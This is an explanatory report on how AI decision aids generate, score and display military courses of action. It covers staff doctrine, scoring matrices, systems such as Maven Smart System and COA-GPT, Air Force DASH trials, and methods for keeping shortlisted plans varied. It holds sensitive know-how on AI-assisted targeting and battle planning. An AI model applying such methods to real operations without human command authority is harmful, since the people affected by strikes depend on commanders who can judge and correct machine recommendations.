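# How AI decision aids should present courses of action to military commanders

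## What does a commander choose between, and how?

A course of action is one possible plan for accomplishing a military mission. It states who does what, where, when and with what resources. A headquarters staff normally drafts a few, compares them and recommends one, and the commander decides. Programs called decision aids now do part of this work. They generate, score or display courses of action for the commander, and recent ones can produce more plans than anyone has time to read.

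How those plans should look on a screen depends on how commanders choose, and there are two competing accounts of this. Planning manuals describe officers comparing several plans side by side and scoring them. The other account comes from interviews in the 1980s with experienced firefighters, who hardly ever compared options.

### From mission to order

The US Army plans with a seven-step procedure called the military decision-making process. A headquarters first receives a mission and works out how long it has to plan. In mission analysis, the staff collects the facts, lists its assumptions and writes a mission statement. It then develops courses of action, wargames them, compares them and takes them to the commander for approval. In the last step, the staff turns the approved plan into orders. Kase, Hung and colleagues (2022) write in *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence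 Decision-Making for Mission Planning* that this process takes days or weeks, and they criticize how rigid the assumptions become along the way.

The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a handbook for staff officers, details the middle steps. To develop a course of action, planners start with a sketch of the terrain, enemy positions and their own units. They weigh the two sides' strengths, decide which task will directly accomplish the mission and which tasks will support it, and then assign units from a common pool. They use rules of thumb to allocate units, such as that a deliberate attack needs about three times the enemy's strength and a prepared defence can hold against three times its own. They then produce a finished sketch and a written statement, so the commander sees each plan in pictures and prose well before anyone attaches a number to it. The commander can also specify in advance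 how many plans to develop and of what type, and may reduce the number or dictate the options when time is short.

Most of the numbers come from wargaming. One officer plays the enemy commander and another the friendly one, and they play out each plan on the map. The logistics section checks whether transport and supplies would be enough. The personnel section estimates casualties with help from the surgeon's staff.

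A plan also has to pass five tests. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* gives each a one-line definition, which comes to this:

- Feasible: the force can do it with the time, space and resources available.
- Acceptable: the result is worth the cost.
- Suitable: it accomplishes the task and the purpose behind it.
- Distinguishable: it differs from the other courses of action.
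- Complete: it deals with all the tasks.

These criteria are pass-or-fail. *COA War Game*, a Marine Corps University training module, separates them from a second set that the commander picks for each mission, such as speed, risk, limits on casualties, ease of supply or political considerations. Plans that pass the first set are then compared using the second.

Distinguishability is the only criterion that nobody can test on a single plan. A staff can compare three hand-drawn sketches at a glance. But if software produces a thousand plans, and many differ only in a departure time or the order of two units, most will be too similar to another plan to pass, and no staff could check this by eye. Somebody has to decide how different plans must be, and the one-line definition offers no measure.

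### The comparison matrix

The U.S. Army handbook recommends comparing courses of action in a decision matrix, a table that lists the name and definition of each criterion, then the raw figure and score for every course of action, then a total. Here is an example for capturing a bridge, with invented figures. Each cell holds the raw figure followed by two scores, each from a different scoring technique in the handbook.

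| Criterion and definition | Direct attack | Flank attack | Wide detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: hours from order to capture | 10 (rank 1; value 100) | 11 (rank 2; value 90) | 20 (rank 3; value 0) |
| Fuel: gallons used | 4,000 (rank 1; value 100) | 4,100 (rank 2; value 95) | 6,000 (rank 3; value 0) |
| Losses: expected casualties | 30 (rank 3; value 0) | 12 (rank 2; value 90) | 10 (rank 1; value 100) |
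| Sum of ranks (lowest wins) | **5** | 6 | 7 |
| Sum of relative values (highest wins) | 200 | **275** | 100 |

In the ranking technique, the staff ranks the plans on each criterion, with 1 for the best, and adds up the ranks. The direct attack has the lowest total and wins. It gains one place on fuel by using 100 fewer gallons and loses one place on casualties by causing 18 more, so the sum treats the two differences as equal. The handbook warns of this problem, giving the example of a gallon of fuel counting as much as a casualty.

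The relative-value technique preserves the size of the differences between plans. The worst raw figure gets 0, the best gets 100, and the others are scored in proportion between them. By this method, the flank attack wins easily. The technique also has a weakness, because the scale depends on the best and worst plans being compared. The only drawback the handbook mentions is that the arithmetic is harder. It also describes two cruder methods: short written lists of advantages and disadvantages, which are slow to compare under pressure, and plus and minus signs, which are quick but oversimplify anything complicated.

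All of this assumes that the criteria count equally. If the commander cares more about some than others, the staff applies criteria weights, which set how much each criterion counts in the score. Weighting is easy to get wrong. In April 2016 the U.S. Army issued a change to its manual *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), partly to correct errors in how to weight evaluation criteria.

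A deeper worry is that the cells may hold inaccurate or incomplete measures. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls the "body count" by which the Pentagon measured progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the count to please their superiors, and even an accurate count would not have measured the enemy's determination to go on. Gallitelli, an Italian Army officer, accepts the use of metrics but argues that morale, leadership and surprise often decide battles and that no one has found a reliable way to quantify them. A planning program that scores ten thousand plans on the same incomplete criteria leaves these factors out of every score.

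The handbook calls its matrix "a starting point for dialogue" and tells staffs to remind the commander of the definitions and raw figures behind the scores. At the approval step, the commander can pick a plan, modify one, give the staff an entirely different one, or reject them all, in which case development starts again. A decision aid that only lets the commander select from a list gives them fewer options than the paper process did.

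### When there are more than three

Suppose the staff adds a fourth plan to the bridge example, a split attack that takes 12 hours, 4,500 gallons and 15 casualties. Nobody should choose it, because the flank attack is better on all three counts. But adding it moves the direct attack from third to fourth on casualties, which raises its total to 6. The direct attack was leading, and now it ties with the flank attack. A staff might notice this with three or four plans, but the method is a poor way to score thousands, because a plan's score depends on which other plans are present.

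The Pareto front and near-optimality help to sort large sets of options. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option beats on one criterion without being worse on another. The direct attack, the flank attack and the wide detour are on it, but the split attack is not, since switching between any of the first three improves some criteria and worsens others. A near-optimal option scores within a stated tolerance of the highest score found. Kase and colleagues want future displays to explain a small list of "optimal and near-optimal" strategies, along with the risks and rewards of each.

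The two sets can differ greatly. The flank attack scores 275 for relative value, the split attack 230 and the direct attack 200. With a tolerance of 50 points, the near-optimal list includes the split attack, which is worse than the flank attack in every respect, and omits the direct attack, which is the fastest plan. A commander who must have the bridge in ten hours would never see the only plan that would take it in time. The front, however, does not show which of its plans are good overall, and it can grow very long when there are many criteria.

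### Choosing without comparing

When the psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders decide, one chief told him that he made no decisions and just followed protocol, then admitted that the protocol was not written down. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* tells this story and explains the model that Klein's team built from such interviews.

The recognition-primed decision model has two loops. In the first, the commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, and so knows which cues to watch, which goals are plausible, what to expect next and what response is typical. If events contradict the expectation, the commander reassesses the situation. In the second loop, the commander imagines carrying out the typical response. If it would work, the commander chooses it. If it would nearly work, the commander adjusts it, and if it cannot be fixed,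 considers the next response that comes to mind. The commander does not rate options against criteria and rarely considers two at once.

Klein's team defined a decision point as any moment when a novice might have acted differently from the expert. They classed 117 of the 134 they found (87%) as recognition-primed. In the firefighter study, 78% of decisions took less than a minute, which leaves no time to compare options in a matrix.

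It is less clear how far this applies to a military headquarters. ShadowBox sells training based on the model. It cites later research on soldiers and fighter pilots, but the count itself relies largely on what people remembered about their own thinking, and they might not remember a quick comparison. The exceptions matter more, because most of them came from one difficult incident that lasted several days, in which the firefighters lacked experience and called in outside consultants. ShadowBox treats this incident as untypical. It probably is for fires, but a staff planning an unfamiliar operation over several days with specialists available is in a situation much more like that incident than like a house fire.

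Australia has put both accounts into one manual. *The Conceptual Evolution of the Australian Army's ... Planning Processes* describes doctrine from November 2024 that gives the commander a rapid process based on pattern matching and the staff a separate, deliberate one. In the rapid process, the commander develops and analyses courses of action only if no suitable response comes to mind. The staff must develop at least one plan and sometimes develops more. The doctrine thus treats people as choosing in both ways, depending on how much time they have and how familiar the situation is.

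### Two kinds of display

A designer who believes the manuals will build a table or chart that compares all the options side by side on the same criteria. The differences are easy to read, so the commander can judge which plan is better and by how much.

A commander making a recognition-primed choice instead wants to see one plan on a map, moving through time, with the events that should happen if the plan is working and the signs that it is not. The commander is judging whether this plan will work and, if not, what would fix it, so the display needs a way to edit the plan and a second plan in reserve. The order in which the software shows plans also matters a great deal, because someone who takes the first workable option will very often take whichever is shown first.

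Neither account covers plans that come from a machine. Klein's fire commanders thought of the plan themselves from what they saw at the scene, so understanding the situation and understanding the option were nearly the same thing. A commander who is given a plan has not done this. Researchers therefore separate situation awareness, which is knowing what is going on, from option awareness, which is knowing how desirable the options are compared with one another, and why. Experimenters have since built displays for option awareness. In the bridge example, a commander could know the position of every enemy platoon and still not know that one more hour and 100 gallons of fuel would prevent 18 casualties. Conversely, a commander absorbed in the table may miss that the enemy has moved, in which case the casualty figures are wrong.

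### What commanders see in 2026

The system with the longest public record is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names the Joint Staff, the US combatant commands and NATO allies among its users. It also reports that US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. The account draws partly on Palantir's own documents and partly on public Pentagon demonstrations. The user sees a map that combines many sources of intelligence. Image-recognition software draws yellow boxes around possible targets. When the user selects one, the system proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

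That is a small comparison matrix, but for a much narrower choice than a course of action, because the target is already given and the only choice left is which asset to send. The comparisons CSIS describes do not include expected casualties or the effect on the wider operation.

A newer tool, Agent Network, is meant to do more. The Pentagon announced it on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. It uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders "clearly presented options" within seconds, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The release leaves out how many options appear, in what form, and whether the software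 ranks them. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence intelligence official outside the programme says that governing all the agents now spreading through the department would be nearly impossible.

Less is public about Thunderforge, a planning project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a Breaking Defense item, tied to an eBook by the AI company Scale AI, that places the tool at US Pacific Command and US European Command. According to the item, unnamed independent testers found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, at equal or better quality. Mission analysis is the second of the seven steps, so even if accurate, the finding doesn't show how well anyone chose between plans. Other tools are still being tested, including the entrants in the Air Force's DASH experiments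 and COA-GPT, an Army research testbed. Soldiers direct COA-GPT by drawing on a shared map, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) is a Marine planner's account of using a language model inside Maven Smart System to define the roles and missions of US Forces Japan. The model produced a series of tidy frameworks. Each was defensible, but each failed in a different place, usually because it promoted one of the command's roles at the expense of another. The planners recommended none of them as the single answer and instead advised the commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own mission. The account covers one headquarters and a broader kind of planning than a bridge attack, but it bears on the distinguishability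 test. Many of the frameworks only appeared to differ, and the useful information for the commander was where each one failed.

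## How do AI systems produce and score the options?

Software generates courses of action in two main ways. It can test thousands of plans in a simulation and keep those with the best results, or a language model can draft a few plans from a description of the mission. With simulation, the display can show numbers for every plan but little explanation. A language model provides a fluent explanation to show, but any numbers have to come from another source. Newer systems combine the two methods.

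### Searching with a simulation

The Swedish Defence Research Agency has published an unusually complete description of the first method. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, asked where a mechanised battalion should place its platoons to stop an enemy crossing Rådmansö, near the Swedish town of Norrtälje. They marked 14 boxes on the map where fighting could happen, and a plan assigns each platoon to a box. Sixteen platoons allow about two billion billion plans, far too many to test, so the program searches:

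1. It starts with 256 plans from a statistical design that spreads them evenly over the possibilities.
2. It simulates each plan, gives it a value and ranks all 256.
3. It makes new plans from old ones, picking the top plan 256 times as often as the bottom one. About 40% of the time it moves one platoon to another box, usually a nearby one. Otherwise it nearly always mixes two plans, taking each platoon's position from one or the other at random.
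4. It simulates each new plan, adds it to the pool and drops the worst.
5. It stops when 17 rounds in a row have put no new plan among the best 40.

With ten platoons, the program evaluates about 4,500 plans and takes about 456 seconds on twelve processor cores.

In the simulation, platoons drive to their boxes at 30 km/h. When the two sides meet, the program looks up the losses in tables from the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth. The result depends on the ratio of strengths and the type of fight, such as a deliberate attack on a prepared defence. The program works out the type from when each side arrived. A unit that falls to 30% of its original strength drops out. After a win, the program tries many onward moves for the surviving platoons and keeps the best.

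Each plan then gets a value, where lower is better:

value = surviving enemy strength + 0.2 × own losses − 0.1 × enemy losses

Each side starts with the same strength in every plan, so ranking by this formula is the same as ranking by 1.1 × surviving enemy strength − 0.2 × surviving own strength. The program will therefore give up as many as 5.5 units of its own side's strength to stop one more unit of the enemy's. Schubert and colleagues chose the weights to put stopping the enemy first and limiting losses second. A commander who has to fight again the next day might want a very different ratio, but a map of recommended positions would not show the one the program uses.

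The simulation also omits terrain and weather, and the enemy follows routes recorded in a 2003 demonstration regardless of how the battle goes. In the simulation, seven platoons are enough to stop sixteen, probably largely because the enemy never changes its route. Each fight has a single outcome, read from a table, so a plan's value doesn't show the commander how much luck could change the result.

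For each plan, the display receives every platoon's position, the plan's value, and a fight-by-fight record of both sides' strength. An officer can replay the record on a map, which suits someone who judges a plan by imagining it unfold. The program also groups plans with similar positions and values. It draws the ten best groups as circles, sized by the number of plans in the group and coloured by the value of its best plan. The labels on the circles show averages, which can mislead. The top group for seven platoons has an average of 4.57 infantry platoons in one box, which a commander cannot order. The best plan in that group puts five there. Schubert and colleagues list how a decision-maker would interact with the system as an open question.

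Other researchers train a program instead of searching afresh for each battle. In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly fights the simulated battle and learns from its scores. Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods*, used an approximation of the simulation that runs about 10,000 times faster than real time. However, *AGAMOTTO* (2026) describes the training time for pure reinforcement learning as prohibitive, and describes combining it with imitation learning, in which the program copies examples, as more promising.

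### Drafting with a language model

COA-GPT, the Army testbed that soldiers now direct by drawing on a map, began in 2024 as a text assistant. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a few lines of doctrine, a mission, the coordinates of four bridges and a list of every unit on both sides. Within seconds, the model returned a plan with a name, a short description and one order for each friendly unit. An earlier program for the same scenario had needed to train on 112,000 simulated battles.

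The prompt also required the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five tests in the planning manuals. Staff officers use those tests to check someone's work, but here the model wrote both the plans and the arguments that they passed.

A person then saw the plan as arrows on a map with a summary, and typed corrections. In the experiment, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two corrections every time. The first told the friendly aircraft to attack the enemy's aircraft. The second sent a scout to hold one bridge and split the remaining ground units into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. They ran the plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, against an enemy that stayed in place except for one air patrol on a fixed route. A plan gained 10 points for each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge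 and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit that retreated over a bridge or was destroyed.

The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert on average and beat the earlier trained programs. It also lost more friendly units than they did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this is because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, while the expert and the trained programs steered their units throughout. If so, the experiment compared ways of controlling units as much as it compared plans. Losing a friendly unit subtracts as many points as destroying an enemy unit adds, so a victory with heavy losses can get the same total as a cautious one, and a display that shows only the total hides the difference.

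A newer system, described in *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tests a language model's drafts much more rigorously. It divides the drafting of air attacks among several software agents. One proposes routes, another estimates each route's chance of success, losses and time, and a third turns the routes into timed orders. A rule checker then sends back any order that breaks a physical limit, such as the ammunition available. In a test against a simple opponent, plans made this way succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 72% for plans drafted in one step. The system runs the finished plans through repeated simulated battles and ranks them by a weighted score that rewards success and subtracts for losses, ammunition used and straying from the planned path.

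Huang and colleagues also ran seven plans against three versions of the simulated opponent, and the plans ranked very differently against each. One plan had the lowest success rate against the first opponent (62%), the highest against the second (90%) and the joint lowest against the third (53.3%). Some of this may be chance. The paper gives 100 runs as its standard, but these percentages look more like the result of 10 to 50 runs per plan, which would leave each one uncertain by several points or more. Even so, a commander who sees "90% success" needs to know which enemy the simulation assumed.

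Separately, Huang and colleagues compared the simulation's ranking of seven plans with rankings that human experts and a language model made on paper. The experts' ranking matched the simulation's except that they swapped the top two plans. The language model chose the same top plan as the simulation but misplaced four of the others. This is some evidence against letting a language model score plans by reading them, but the comparison covered only seven plans and treated results against one simulated opponent as the correct ranking.

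Language models also miss things before any plan exists. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief, which an AI judge marked against a checklist written by experts. The best model got 62% of the items right, but there is no human score to compare with, because the planners involved graded briefs and wrote none. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 58% for points that a document stated outright and 33% for judgments that a planner has to infer. Six in ten failures were omissions. If a brief omits a constraint, the plans built on it may all break that constraint, and the commander will see nothing wrong on the screen.

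With this method, the display can show a name, a sketch and a paragraph of reasons for each option, plus results if someone has added a simulation. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, argue that a commander also needs to see how each predicted outcome came about and in which phase a plan gained or lost its advantage. A simulation's log contains that information, but a language model's paragraph might not, since the model can write its reasons before anyone has simulated the plan.

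### The Air Force trials

The US Air Force has compared such tools with its own personnel in two-week trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In DASH-2, in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team built software to choose the best available weapon for a given target. Officials called the software's outputs courses of action, although the choice was as narrow as the one in Maven Smart System. The trial compared crews using the software with crews working without it.

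Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, according to the official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem from each company, with about three minutes per problem to read them. Operators saw a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. With so many solutions, which ones anybody considers depends largely on the ranking.

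Many of the solutions were wrong. Henley writes that the software was about as accurate as the humans, and that in one case a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, 1,800 of 6,000 recommendations would be invalid. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a cloudy day. That weapon could score well on range and timing and still be useless, so an operator who saw only its rank would have no reason to doubt it.

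The reported figures for speed and number of options conflict. Claude recalled that the software took about 8 seconds and the operators 16 minutes, which would make the software about 120 times as fast. He also recalled that it produced 10 options to their 3, or about three times as many. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times as fast and produced thirty times as many solutions. The two officers may have been describing different tools or tasks. The software was clearly much faster, but none of these multiples is reliable.

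DASH-3, in autumn 2025, came closer to real planning. Participants planned sequences of actions, such as an airstrike with its routes, refuelling and supporting aircraft, or the protection of a drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official account, reports that the tools took less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

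These figures compare the best of several tools with the people as a group. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* gives a rate for the other tools, so a typical one may have done much worse. Ohlund gave Breaking Defense other reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the tools received about 20 pages of background, but the company behind the winning tool had cleaned up all the data and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. People also had to work with unclassified stand-ins for the systems they knew. Weather affected the experiment only when organisers announced its effects,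 so the kind of mistake Claude described had little chance to show up. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

DASH-3 is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can produce sound plans for unfamiliar problems faster than stressed people can. But the 97% and 48% figures describe only the plans, and a commander might still choose badly from a list of machine plans.

Later trials have added little evidence on the quality of AI-generated plans. In May 2026, the Air Force linked three tools. The first identified objects, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the third generated courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, a captain said the team could now do five or six tasks in the time one used to take, which was up to an hour, but the data analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2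 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account of a later DASH trial, gives no viability figures. It quotes Ohlund on moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer", for which a percentage of valid plans is least informative.

### Six ways to supply a base

Suppose a base is cut off and needs supplies. A decision aid has generated six courses of action and rated each from 0 to 100 on three criteria, with higher ratings being better. Timeliness is how soon the supplies arrive, force preservation is how well the plan avoids losses, and economy is how little fuel and transport it uses. The criteria have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in that order. Option A is rated 90, 60 and 70, so its overall score is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 77.

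| Option | Timeliness | Force preservation | Economy | Score | Chance it is truly better than A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: north road | 90 | 60 | 70 | 77 | – |
| B: north road, an hour later | 88 | 62 | 70 | 76.6 | 46% |
| C: north road, different escort | 89 | 61 | 68 | 76.4 | 44% |
| D: south track by night | 70 | 90 | 65 | 75 | 32% |
| E: river crossing | 60 | 80 | 95 | 73 | 17% |
| F: airlift | 95 | 40 | 30 | 65.5 | under 1% |

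The last column assumes that each score has a standard error of 3 points and that the errors are normally distributed and independent. The true score would therefore lie within 3 points of the reported one about two-thirds of the time, and the error in one option's score would not help predict the error in another's.

A scores 2 points higher than D. When two independent scores each have a standard error of 3, the difference between them has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24. The 2-point gap is about 0.47 of that standard error. In a normal distribution, a value falls more than 0.47 standard errors below the average about 32% of the time, so there is about a 32% chance that D is truly better than A. The same arithmetic gives the other figures in the column. A is still the option most likely to be the best, but the chance that it is the best of all six is only about one in three.

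If a simulation estimates a success rate of around 60%, 100 runs leave a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 270 runs, so assuming a 3-point error is not pessimistic. More runs reduce only the error that comes from chance, not the error from a wrong estimate of the enemy or a map that shows a road in better condition than it is.

Errors of that kind are rarely independent. A, B and C all use the north road. Suppose the aid has underestimated the danger of ambush there, and each option's score for force preservation should be 10 points lower. With a weight of 0.3, their totals each drop by 3 points, to 74, 73.6 and 73.4, and D now leads with 75. One wrong assumption had put all of the top three options ahead of D, which is a good reason to want a varied shortlist.

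A ranked list shows none of this. Like the rank sums in a staff's matrix, it hides the size of the gaps, which here range from 0.2 points between B and C to 7.5 between E and F. Printing scores such as 76.6 and 76.4 beside the options makes the list more misleading, because the decimals suggest more precision than a standard error of 3 allows. The commander sees a firm order, but the scores give good grounds only for putting F last and, at most, weak grounds for preferring A to D.

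Searching through thousands of plans adds another distortion, because the plan with the highest score is often one the model has overrated. If 1,000 plans were equally good and each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be nearly 10 points too high on average. A search can also select a plan that scores well because of a mistake in the simulation. Schubert's program ignores terrain, so it may choose a box where tanks would get stuck.

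Even with perfect estimates, a weighted sum of this kind also can't capture some requirements, such as deadlines, because a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Suppose the base will run out of ammunition before the river convoy can get there. E still scores 73 because its economy makes up for its lateness, although a convoy that arrives too late is worth nothing. The aid needs a separate rule that removes any plan that misses the deadline, and somebody has to know about the deadline and enter it.

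The score also leaves out what happens after the convoy arrives. Using the south track might reveal it to the enemy and make it useless for the next delivery, while the airlift might tie up aircraft that another unit needs to evacuate its wounded. The garrison's commander may have said that they can hold for another day but sounded unconvincing. A staff officer who heard that call has a good reason to choose A over D, or even F over both, but that reason doesn't fit in any of the three columns.

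## Which of the near-equal options should reach the screen?

A decision aid that lists the three highest-scoring convoy plans will list A, B and C. These are versions of one plan with slightly different departure times or escorts, and all of them fail if the enemy has mined the north road. The south track (D) and the river crossing (E) score only 2 and 4 points less than A and don't depend on that road, but a top-three list leaves them out.

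Keeping only the Pareto front doesn't help, because all six plans are on it. B, for instance, scores 2 points lower than A on timeliness but 2 points higher on force preservation, so neither beats the other outright. A search through thousands of plans can turn up hundreds of such variants, enough to fill the top of the ranking ahead of any plan that uses another route.

### Good and far apart

Planners of sewers and land use faced this problem decades ago. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), E. Downey Brill, a civil engineer at the University of Illinois, argued that planning models always omit things that matter, so the best plan in the model is often not the best plan in reality. The best real plan may even score worse than another plan on every criterion in the model.

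In the bridge example, the split attack was slower than the flank attack, used more fuel and lost more lives. But suppose that only the flank attack passes through a refugee camp, and that nobody made civilian deaths a criterion. The split attack could then be the right choice, but a filter that kept only the Pareto front would have removed it.

Brill concluded that planners should use models to generate alternatives for people to judge, and should stop expecting models to provide "the answer". Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) named this approach in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*. They wanted a small number of plans that all do well on the criteria in the model but specify very different decisions. Some of those plans may be much better than others on whatever the model omits.

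Their search method, Hop, Skip and Jump, needs only ordinary optimisation software. Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, applied it to a network of wastewater plants and pipes:

1. Find the cheapest plan.
2. Set a ceiling somewhat above its cost, such as 10% more.
3. Among all the plans under the ceiling, find the one that makes least use of whatever the first plan used.
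4. Add the new plan's components to the things to avoid, and search again.
5. Stop when no new plan appears, or when there are enough.

For the convoy, the maximum cost is replaced by a minimum score. With a tolerance of five points, every plan must score at least 72. The first search finds A. The next two look for plans that use the north road as little as possible, and find D and E. The airlift (F) also avoids the road, but its score of 65.5 is too low.

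Chang and colleagues insisted on comparing the decisions in each plan as well as the results. Two convoys could have the same ratings for time, losses and fuel but use different roads, only one of them mined. They also criticized an earlier method for measuring how much each alternative differed from the best plan but not how much the alternatives differed from each other. That method could count two night convoys leaving ten minutes apart on the south track as good alternatives because both are very different from A, though they are nearly identical to each other.

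The case for showing alternatives is stronger when the scores are uncertain. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), which applies the approach to power grids, points out that near-optimal solutions can differ by much less than the uncertainty in the problem. That is true of A and D, so a commander who picks D for a reason the model leaves out may be giving up nothing.

*MGA* (Brill, Flach and colleagues, 1990) reports some experimental evidence that people working with software do better with a few different alternatives than with a set of similar ones. Most work since then has focused on producing varied lists, and much less on checking how people use them.

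### Keeping battle plans apart

An early military attempt was FOX-GA, a planning tool for a brigade attacking an enemy battalion (Hayes and Schlabach, 1998). It searched a space of about 45 billion valid plans with a genetic algorithm, which combines pairs of existing plans into new ones and keeps the best. Unless something prevents it, this kind of search tends to fill up with near copies of its best plan, but the officers wanted options with different trade-offs.

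Many programs find their own groups of similar plans. Hayes and Schlabach worried that officers would not recognise such groups, so they defined the groups in advance. Each group, or niche, contained plans with the same formation, meaning that the same units went down the same routes. Officers regarded plans with the same formation as variants of one plan, and could tell formations apart at a glance on a map.

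When two parent plans produced two offspring, the program kept the best of the four and then the next best plan that used a different formation. If the four were A, B, C and D from the convoy example, with routes in place of formations, it would keep A and D, although B and C both score higher than D. The program compares plans only within each family of four, so the rule favours variety in the whole pool but doesn't guarantee it.

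FOX-GA tested 3,000 plans a minute, each against six possible enemy plans, and was meant to show an officer the best 10 to 20. Hayes and Schlabach compared it with a search that started from random plans and improved them. FOX-GA covered only 23 formations, compared with the other program's 45, but its plans within each formation were better. They argued that a smaller choice of good plans is better than a wide choice of mediocre ones. The lost variety probably mattered little here, since 23 formations are more than enough to fill a list of 20. However, the study compared computer searches, and detailed trials with officers had not yet been done. *Distributed course-of-action planning using genetic algorithms, XML, and JMS* (Ruda, Burge and colleagues, 2001) describes a later planner that built on FOX and also suggested a small number of plans.

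A recent program, GenCOA, generates varied plans for a different reason. Rain or a blocked road can ruin a plan between the briefing and the operation, so the staff needs others that don't fail in the same way. *Automated Generation of Diverse Courses of Actions for Multi-Agent Operations* (Poddar, Esfahani and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan as a division of tasks among crews or robots. The distance between two plans grows with the number of tasks they assign to different crews or robots.

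The program measures the diversity of a whole pool by joining all its plans with the shortest possible network of links, known as a minimum spanning tree, and adding up the lengths of the links. An exact copy of a plan adds a link of length zero, so copies don't raise the total. Poddar and colleagues warn that searching for diversity alone can produce very lopsided plans, some of them impossible to finish in time, so they add a second term that rewards giving tasks to the crews best suited to them. The program takes about 50 minutes to plan up to 20 courses of action for five crews and 100 tasks. That might suit a staff with a day to plan, but not a commander who must decide within the hour.

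### A recommender for command and control

Online shops use recommender systems to choose which few of their products each customer sees. *Recommender System Metaheuristic for Optimizing Decision-Making Computation* (2023) adapts the idea to ARAKNID, a command system developed with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It is a "top-K" recommender, where K is the length of the list. In the main tests it picked 10 plans from 100, using four measures:

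- Optimality compares possible rankings by the percentage of the Pareto front they cover.
- Diversity rewards plans that differ from one another.
- Feedback predicts how the user would rate each plan, from earlier users' choices and from the results of simulations and real operations.
- Preference is a weighted sum of the plan's ratings, with weights that the user enters.

For diversity, the recommender takes one top plan as a "linchpin" and uses a maximin rule to pick the others, making the smallest distance between plans as large as possible. Each distance has two parts. The Hamming distance is the number of descriptive items, such as unit type, that differ, and the Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the plans' numerical values.

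In the convoy ratings, A and D differ by 20 in timeliness, 30 in force preservation and 5 in economy, so the Euclidean distance between them is √(20² + 30² + 5²), or 36.4. A and B are only 2.8 apart.

| Plans on the list | Smallest distance between two plans | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2.4 | 76.7 |
| A, D, E | 33.2 | 75.0 |
| A, E, F | 43.9 | 71.8 |

With A as the linchpin, the maximin rule on its own selects A, E and F. It selects F, the airlift, over the south track because the airlift's ratings are more unusual, mainly because two of them are bad. Hop, Skip and Jump excludes F with a fixed floor. The recommender weighs diversity against its other three measures, so whether it lists F depends on the weights.

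Those measures conflict. When the developers raised the weight on feedback from zero to 33%, optimality and diversity generally fell. This is unsurprising, since feedback favours the kinds of plan people have liked before.

In a simulated command system, the recommender also selected which plans to work out in full. With optimality as its only measure, the resulting plans scored 9.1% below the best possible on average. With all four measures, scores fell much further. A varied list will nearly always have a lower average than the top of the ranking, so a lower score is not necessarily a fault. The drop is worth accepting if commanders make better choices from the varied list, but the developers tested the full recommender on randomly generated data, without commanders. They used optimality alone when they tried a simpler version in ARAKNID itself.

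### Judging a list by its best plan

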